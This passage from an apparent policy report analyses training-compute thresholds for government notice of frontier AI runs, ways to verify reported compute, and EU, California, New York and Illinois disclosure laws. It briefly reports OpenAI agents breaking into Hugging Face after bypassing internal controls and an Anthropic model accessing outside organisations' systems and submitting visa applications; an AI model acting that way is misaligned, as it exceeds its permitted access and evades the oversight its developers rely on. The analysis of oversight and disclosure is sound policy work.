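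The trade groups were thus willing in 2024 to accept a form of notice that OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals omit, even though those proposals are much more demanding. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI prefers rules based on capabilities, which developers usually discover too late to give notice before the run. Anthropic could add such a notice more easily, because its framework already uses a count of operations to decide which developers to cover.

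OpenAI's blueprint would give officials some information about unreleased models. It calls for periodic outside assessments of powerful models in internal use, and for companies to share measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. CAISI might learn about a secret model this way, but probably only after the company had trained it and begun using it. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) made federal visibility into frontier development one of the three main parts of its own blueprint.

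The companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal framework to replace state rules on the same frontier risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as strong as the toughest measures in its own framework. Other companies have complained about following several sets of rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported in April that the industry wanted a single federal standard.

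Some opposition to new federal rules remained in September. President Trump said existing powers were enough. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating over a safety bill while OpenAI lobbied Congress in public and in private. OpenAI wants a law but still opposes giving CAISI a veto over releases, and a bill could satisfy the company's September request without requiring developers to notify the government of any training runs.

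## Is training compute a sound trigger, and can the reports be checked?

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is a good trigger for a short early notice, but it is a poor measure of danger and has become a worse one since governments first adopted it. Officials could probably detect a large undeclared run from records that cloud companies, chip sellers and power suppliers already keep. They would find it much harder to prove that a developer had understated its compute to stay just below a threshold.

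### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute as a first filter, before more expensive tests. A company can estimate its compute before training, whereas test scores come later and the tests go out of date. A developer that deliberately uses less compute to stay under the threshold will normally get a worse model. Large runs are also expensive, so most small companies stay below the threshold. Heim and Koessler put the cost at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using what they called an optimistic price for renting chips.

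The link between compute and danger is the weakest part of the case for a compute trigger. More compute usually lowers a model's loss, which is its error when predicting text it has not seen. Models with lower loss are usually more capable, and more capable models are usually riskier. Heim and Koessler accept that all three relationships are imprecise. They would therefore use compute to determine which companies must notify the government and run tests, but not to determine which safeguards a company ultimately needs.

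They expected any weakening of these links to be gradual. But Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. A rule based only on pretraining could have treated the two models the same.

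### How many models cross the thresholds

Most developers keep their training compute secret, so nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models exceed a given threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute, listed 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 operations in mid-2025, and another 22 that it could not rule out. It put only two above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26. When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch often estimated compute from the model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

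The totals must be higher now. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. It projected more than 200 by 2030. For the lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

The projection for 10^26 may turn out too high. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including models that advanced the frontier, and that some took far fewer (the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). Four days earlier, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, had associated leading models with roughly 10^27 operations (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI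 Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). Both could be right if companies differ widely in efficiency, and McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals.

His disclosure is strong evidence against using 10^26 as the only trigger, because under that trigger the government would have received no notice of most of this year's Claude models. McCandlish also said that this threshold alone would have missed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear how he knows this, because he also said Anthropic cannot see other developers' figures.

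A fixed threshold also goes out of date in two ways. First, chips get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations that costs $112 million on rented chips today would cost $56 million in early 2029 and $28 million in early 2031. More companies would have to report even though a model trained with that much compute would be no more dangerous, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Second, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a growing number of dangerous models fall below the threshold, which is mainly a reason to lower it.

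Heim and Koessler wanted officials to review the US threshold at least every couple of months. They also mentioned a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one-tenth of the largest training run. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, which would put the threshold at about 5 × 10^25 today. But frontier runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so the threshold would rise just as quickly, and the most efficient companies would be the first to drop below it.

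Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to revise its training-compute threshold, which dates from 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

### What to count

The European Commission counts training done after pretraining, and Heim and Koessler would not. The difference rarely mattered when later training was about 1% of the total, but it can matter a lot now. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model made by further training an existing one, gives a count for each stage using the EU's hardware-based method. The total was 4.6 × 10^23 operations, and continued pretraining and one stage of reinforcement learning together made up 85% of it. This model is small, but the report shows that a developer can count stage by stage. Using the developer's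 measured chip efficiency gave a total about 2.2 times as high as assuming the chips ran at 30% of top speed throughout, a much bigger gap than the 30% error the Commission tolerates. A reporting rule should therefore require measured efficiency once a run is over.

Another option is a separate threshold for later training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for international AI agreements, found one that would ban later training above 10^23 operations. Four of the proposals would prohibit training above a stated total, but they disagree on the total, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

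### Four loopholes and their repairs

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways a developer could get a more capable model without crossing a threshold.

Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 more. The resulting model has had 1.1 × 10^26 operations of training, but neither company has done that much. Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning by the second company counted towards the total. Counting all fine-tuning would be impractical, since the Hugging Face site alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

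Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training. They start from the smallest improvement in loss that stands out from random variation, about 2%, and use a published formula for how loss falls as compute grows:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer thus needs about 14.4% more compute to get a detectable improvement, which is rounded up to 15% for the rule. In the example, the second company added 22%, so it would have to report. If it had added 1.3 × 10^25, or 14.4%, it would not have to report, even though the total would be above 10^26. The rule also relies on loss, which barely differed between GPT-4o and o3. Reinforcement learning could make a model much more capable with well under 15% more compute.

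**Distillation and other reuse.** In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in this way can cut the compute needed by up to about ten times. Take a teacher with 400 billion parameters that writes 20 trillion tokens of training text, at about two operations per parameter for each token:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.6 × 10^25 operations

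A student model with 40 billion parameters needs only 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train on that text, less than half the EU's threshold. If the developer must also count the operations used to generate the text, as the Commission expects for private synthetic data, the total is about 2.1 × 10^25, twice the threshold. But a developer that bought the text from another company may not know how many operations the teacher model used.

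Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either covering every student whose teacher was above the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for students. Covering the students of large teachers is simpler, because nobody has to estimate how much less compute a student needs. They also worry that a company could train a huge teacher, keep it secret and sell only the students. A reporting duty tied to the training run instead of the release, like the one in the 2024 proposed rule, would cover that teacher.

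A developer can expand a finished model by adding untrained parameters and training the larger version, which saves between 20% and 76% of the usual compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 operations, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious.

A model can often do better if it uses more computation when answering, either by working longer on a question or by trying many answers and keeping the best. By one estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each answer can make up for about 100 times less in training, so a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^26. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold regimes it reviewed attached any duty to the computation used in answering.

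They propose converting the extra computation into an equivalent amount of training and adding it to the total. This would be very hard to apply because the conversion rate differs between tasks, and a developer filing a notice before training cannot know how long customers will choose to have the model work after release. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the extra computation is expensive to offer to millions of users. That is less reassuring when someone needs only one good answer, such as a way into one company's network.

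A regulator that adopted all these repairs would have several thresholds, most of them based on savings estimated from experiments that, as Pistillo and Villalobos concede, were not designed to measure them. A single lower threshold would close much of the gap with less argument, and since June Anthropic has proposed setting it at 10^25 operations. Sacks objected that this threshold could raise costs for smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. At the same rental price, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $11 million, so he is right that smaller companies would cross it. How much that matters depends on what they would then have to do, since a two-page notice would be a trivial expense but compulsory outside testing might not be.

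### Other triggers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Company size is the easiest to measure because company accounts already include revenue and research spending. It also separates the largest developers from everyone else. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, so the company would be well above the threshold it has itself proposed, $1 billion a year in research spending. But company accounts do not identify individual training runs. Size is more useful for deciding which companies have to report, and a count of operations can then determine which runs they report on.

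Tested capability is closer to what officials care about, but developers usually learn it too late to give notice of a training run. It works better as a backstop for models that fall below a compute threshold. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it should designate ESM3, a biological model trained with about 10^24 operations. The Commission has written that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in these designations. A backstop is necessary in biology, for example, because a threshold low enough to cover specialised biological tools would also cover many harmless systems. Heim and Koessler report that these tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general models.

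OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea as one measure among several but warns that developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would score poorly on perplexity but could still be extremely capable. The paper discusses a cap on new models, but the objection applies equally to a reporting trigger. Perplexity is also closely tied to loss, so it too would have missed most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

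The share of AI research done by AI may be the most important of these measures. Lorica argues that it deserves at least as much attention as model performance, and a company could speed up its research greatly with a model it never releases. There is no agreed way to calculate this share. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month, but usage does not measure how much the agents contribute. Until there is a common definition, a government would do better to ask about this share in the reports than to make the duty to report depend on it.

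### What officials could check

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets officials inspect a company's books and premises, but they would still need something to compare the company's figures with. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that no government had an independent technical way to verify reported compute. He rated 20 possible mechanisms by how close they were to use.

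The methods he considered ready are mostly ordinary records and inspections. At half of top speed, a run of 10^26 operations on 20,000 H100 chips uses about 56 million chip-hours, which a cloud company would have to bill to a customer. Its records also show the type of chip and how the chips were connected. Heim and Koessler considered it an advantage of compute that a cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data. This check fails when a developer owns its chips or divides its work among several providers. The cloud company may also have a stake in its customer, as Amazon has in Anthropic.

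Electricity use provides a rough check on a developer's own data centre. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and an electrical capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, or about 1.6 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 20,000-chip run would draw around 31 megawatts continuously for nearly four months. But a climate simulation can use power in much the same way, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for training.

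Software can help to tell training from other work, and did so with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, though nobody has tested it systematically against a company trying to disguise a run. Even if nobody disguised a run, there would be many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs and the software wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, officials would have to look into about 50 jobs that were not training runs, along with the real ones.

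A registry of advanced chips would take some engineering but no new science, since fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023. Reliable meters inside the chips are much further off. The H100 chip already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner might be able to alter the readings. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and another four years for them to come into wide use. Mathematical proof of training, in which a developer saves copies of the weights during training and a checker repeats short stretches of the run, also needs more research.

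These gaps matter more for a treaty between rival states than for a domestic law. Ansari thinks a reasonable standard is to make tampering evident, not impossible. A good chance of being caught may be enough to deter a company that could lose contracts and investors.

| Method | Sign of a missing report | Sign of a false figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | 56 million chip-hours billed to a customer that filed no notice | Hours that imply far more operations than reported | Does not cover chips the developer owns |
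| Chip purchases | A company bought 50,000 chips but declared 20,000 | A cluster too small to finish the run on the reported dates | Does not show what the chips did |
| Electricity use | A steady 31 megawatts at a site the company calls idle | Much more energy than the reported run needs | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Audit of training logs | Saved weights from a model that is in no notice | Parameters and tokens that do not produce the reported total | The company keeps the logs |
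| Whistleblowers | An employee describes an undeclared run | An employee reveals a stage left out of the count | Depends on someone taking the risk |

Most of these methods are better at finding a missing report than a slightly false one. Officials might know that 20,000 H100s ran for 117 days, but the total is 10^26 operations if the chips averaged 50% of top speed and 9 × 10^25 if they averaged 45%. Bills and power meters would not show which figure is right. An auditor would need the company's measurements of chip efficiency, or the number of model parameters and training tokens. Developers would have less reason to understate the figure if crossing the threshold only meant sending a notice.

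Outsiders can do some of the checking. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). If a company's reported runs accounted for only a small part of its estimated capacity, officials could ask about the rest, though most of that might well be serving customers.

Dean and Larsen (2026) go further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposing that companies log all their computing work and have an independent auditor check the logs. They admit that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That may still be too much error when the developer is very large. If the 6% refers to total computing power, a company with the equivalent of 700,000 H100s could have 42,000 unaccounted for, enough to complete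 a run of 10^26 operations in about 56 days.

To check companies' reports, officials would need information from employees as well as records. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends combining whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting, because developers may no longer need a single large data centre for a frontier run. Dozens of employees are likely to know about a run that costs $100 million, and any of them could tell a regulator if the company failed to report it.

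## Which laws already compel developers to disclose?

Only the European Union's AI Act requires a developer to tell a government about a particular large training run before or during it. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and tell the state about the risks of models they use internally. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three state laws requires a developer to tell the state that a run has started, but they do apply to models that a company never releases, which the AI Act might not cover.

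### Advance notice in the European Union

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. It presumes that a model is that capable if its training takes more than 10^25 operations in total. The current text of *Article 52*, published on the European Commission's website, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

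The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the Act's compute threshold, even if training has not begun. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission as saying that training a large model "takes considerable planning", so developers can know this in advance. A company that approves a run of 5 × 10^25 operations on 3 March and plans to start on 1 May must notify the Commission by 17 March, about six weeks before training begins.

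The rule also works fairly well for late decisions. A developer that decided on 20 April to start a 30-day run on 1 May would have to notify the Commission by 4 May, in the run's first week. Under the quarterly schedule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024, the same notice would not have been due until 15 July.

The provider can argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The extra duties still apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, they end when it informs the provider of its decision. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has notified it of the model.

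Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A confidential notice could therefore lead to a public entry. The article does not specify when the Commission must add a model to the list, which would matter to a company that wanted to keep a training run secret.

According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, that means more than 10^25 operations of further training. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a threshold of 15%. The Commission's threshold excludes nearly every small company that fine-tunes an open model, but it would also exclude a great deal of reinforcement learning on top of a large model.

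### Documents, tests and fines

Record-keeping duties start at a much smaller size. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, including figures on energy use. Providers of free, open models can be exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

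Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Under Article 92, the Commission can also test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when documents are not enough or it is investigating a systemic risk. Ball and Frazier doubted that any American law lets a president compel this kind of access.

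To address concerns about leaks, Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets officials ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and requires them to protect trade secrets and source code and to delete the data once they no longer need it. American trade groups requested similar protections from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). These rules reduce the harm from a breach but can't prevent one, and the Commission can still share information with national authorities.

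The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the European market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission could not fine companies for breaching these duties until 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers to an information request. For a developer with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

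*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, relaxed parts of the AI Act in July 2026. The Commission labels the passages that the regulation changed, and none are in Article 52, so the duty to give notice of large training runs seems unchanged.

### The first test of the Commission's powers

The Commission began using its new powers within about ten weeks. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office was looking into the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's access to the systems of three outside organisations.

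Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, cites Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. It could insist on more because it had statutory authority, unlike the White House task force that month.

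These were requests for information, although some headlines called them an investigation. By 6 December the companies had replied and the Commission was "currently assessing" their answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could open that month. Virkkunen's list of subjects did not include late or missing notices of training runs, so it is still unclear how strictly the Commission will enforce the two-week deadline.

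Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A provider is someone who develops a model and places it on the market or has one developed for that purpose. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company whose unreleased model broke out during testing can therefore argue that there was no regulated model and no provider.

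The Commission could reply that the exemption ends when a model reaches the market, so it would not protect a company whose agents ran on a model already available to European customers. It could also point out that providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if the Act excluded everything before release. A third reply is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. This is the weakest of the three, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and neither company planned an attack.

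The exemption therefore looks strong for a wholly new model still in testing and much weaker for one already on sale. The Commission's guidelines can't settle the point, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Models that never reach the market

The same exemption complicates advance notice. Article 52 requires companies to report some models before they exist, but the definition excludes models still in development. If every unreleased model were exempt, companies would hardly ever have to give notice before release, and the words "will be met" in Article 52 would have almost no effect.

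The most natural way to reconcile the two is to ask what the developer intends. The European Commission writes that providers must notify it about models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market". A company that plans to sell its model in Europe would have to notify the Commission in advance, while one that plans to keep its model private would have a good argument that it doesn't have to.

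The Commission narrows that gap by treating a model as placed on the market if it is used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A secret model used to decide which European customers get refunds would probably count, but one used only to suggest experiments to the company's researchers probably would not. A large "teacher" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller model for sale falls in between, and a company could reasonably argue that it is a research tool.

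A rule based on intention is also difficult to enforce. A developer can honestly have no plans in March to release a model and then change its mind in September. It could deliberately delay the formal decision, and officials would have trouble proving that the delay was deliberate.

### What California collects

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

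A company can thus become a frontier developer on the day it starts a run, but the law does not require it to tell California that it has become one.

Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights, respond to incidents and manage the risks of internal use. They must review it every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. When a developer of any size releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short report with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. They do not have to disclose how many operations training took, and they may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why.

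California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of confidential report. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, and large developers must also send summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A large developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, but its public framework must still explain how it assesses these risks, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law.

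These summaries may be the only official information about some unreleased models. Companies submit them after they have a usable model, and the summaries describe risks rather than the training run. An official who reads one carefully might still infer that a new model exists.

The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A start-up that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have to report an incident within 15 days, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. The New York and Illinois laws have the same omission. The compute threshold is a bigger limit. A model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is not a "frontier model" under any of the three laws, so its developer does not have to publish a release report for it, however capable it is.

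In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check their claims. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step but say California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They also want the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

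So far California relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand documents, inspect a data centre or test a model. The attorney general can sue a company that makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but first has to find out that the statements are misleading. The writers know the system well, and some have since moved to organisations with a stake in it, one to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic.

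### New York's and Illinois's additions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies California's thresholds and most of its duties, but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. New York officials must also agree to any alternative schedule for a developer's internal-use summaries, whereas California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule itself.

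Of the states, New York comes closest to requiring disclosure before training. From January, under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Failure to file can cost $1,000 a day.

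If a company that had never trained a model above 10^26 operations filed its first statement, officials could guess that it planned to cross that threshold. But every leading developer will file early on, and after that a new training run will not require a new statement. The state will have a useful list of companies to contact but will not know what they are training.

In theory, New York could fill this gap without another statute. Its new office in the Department of Financial Services "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, and a duty to give notice of large runs would fit that description. The same section authorises the office to adopt rules, so a developer's objection that it can only consider such a requirement, not impose it, would rest on a rather strained reading.

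On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact an AI safety law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the developer and give the auditor its unredacted safety documents. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

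Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether a company has followed the act's rules on frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries. The act does not tell the auditor to recalculate the number of operations in a training run, but the auditor would probably have to look at some training records to know which models the rules cover. The audits and the duty to publish a framework both start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Companies must make statements from January 2027 and renew them yearly.

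| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for most duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Notice of a training run | Within two weeks of knowing it will cross the threshold | None | None | None |
| Statement about the company | None comparable | None | Every two years | Every year |
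| Other regular reports | Documents on request | Internal-use risks, normally quarterly | Internal-use risks, normally quarterly | Internal-use risks, normally quarterly |
| Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
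| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

### Which incidents count

The short deadlines in the state laws apply to critical safety incidents, which all three laws define narrowly and in the same four ways. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of event. The third is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model using deception to get round its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke this.

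The injury condition leaves a large gap in the rule on weights. If a foreign spy copied the weights of a company's most dangerous model and did not use them for a year, the company would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. Yet officials could help most in the days just after the theft.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how uncertain the last category is. Nobody appears to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. California could require a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get past its controls and had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI said its agents had bypassed internal controls, but its lawyers could dispute both the deception and the added risk. The 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted almost certainly fall outside the definition.

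Federal law requires little disclosure from AI developers. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states also require notice when certain kinds of personal data leak. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if no such incident or leak follows.

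### Washington's attempts to displace the state laws

The White House and its allies in Congress have tried since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters then failed to add a ban to the annual defence bill, a move that attorneys general of both parties had opposed.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, including any that forced developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states with laws on the list and asked the president's advisers to draft a federal law.

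An executive order can't cancel a state statute such as SB 53. Only an act of Congress, a treaty, or a regulation that Congress has authorised can preempt state law, and there is no federal statute on training AI models. The task force could argue that California is in effect regulating the whole country's AI industry, which is Congress's job. But in National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states. SB 53 treats developers from every state alike, so it would be at least as hard to attack on this ground. The free-speech objections to reporting laws are more promising for the federal government.

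The order has done little to slow the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act only days later, according to the National Law Review. When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law in July, he said Congress and the president should pass something similar but had been "unwilling", the Daily Herald reported. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws, and Congress had not overridden them by early December 2026.

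Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws now amount to a national compliance standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. They are right about published frameworks and incident reports, but the laws don't require notice of training runs, so the federal government still lacks the information that the 2023 order was meant to provide.

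California and New York can let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incidents instead of the state rule, if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits.

Because these clauses mention guidance, a state might be able to use the voluntary guidance on "control incidents" that federal agencies published in October 2026, provided it matched the state's definitions and deadlines. A developer that chose to follow the guidance would then be bound by it, since breaking the chosen federal standard would violate the state law.

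SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal agency's contract with a frontier developer. If the Pentagon bought a secret model on terms that forbade any disclosure to a state, the company would not have to send California an internal-use summary about it. A president could use such contracts to exempt particular models without help from Congress, but not to suspend the law for everyone.

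### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers of systems above it must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, prepare for safety incidents and submit the results to the science ministry. These reports are closer to California's internal-use summaries than to the EU's notice, because they cover how the company manages risk and not a planned training run. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

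China's 2023 rules require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The authorities look closely at training data and at how the model answers sensitive questions. The rules set no threshold based on the size of a training run, and they exclude models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so officials get no general warning of large runs.

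### One run, seven governments

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. In March 2027 it approves a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, to start in May. It plans to use the model only to help its own researchers, not to release it.

| Government | Run of 5 × 10^25 operations | Same company, run of 1.2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
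| European Union | Probably nothing while the model is purely for research | The same |
| California | Nothing | No notice of the run, but a public framework, internal-use risk summaries and incident reports |
| New York | Nothing | A company statement before development in the state, then much the same as California |
| Illinois | Nothing | A company statement before development in the state, then summaries and incident reports, with a framework and audit from 2028 |
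| US federal government | Nothing under any general AI statute | The same |
| South Korea | Nothing | Results of its risk management, if the law covers its business there |
| China | Nothing | Nothing |

The company could therefore train a model at five times the EU's threshold without having to tell any of these governments. If it trained the larger model, three states would eventually receive reports about its safety practices, but none would have a right to know in advance when the training run would start.

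The European result changes if the company plans from the start to sell the model in Europe, because its notice would then be due within two weeks of the decision in March. If it decides to sell there only in September, the two weeks presumably run from that decision. By then the training is over, staff may have been using the model for months, and the weights could have been stolen at any point during the summer.

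## What would a new federal statute need to say?

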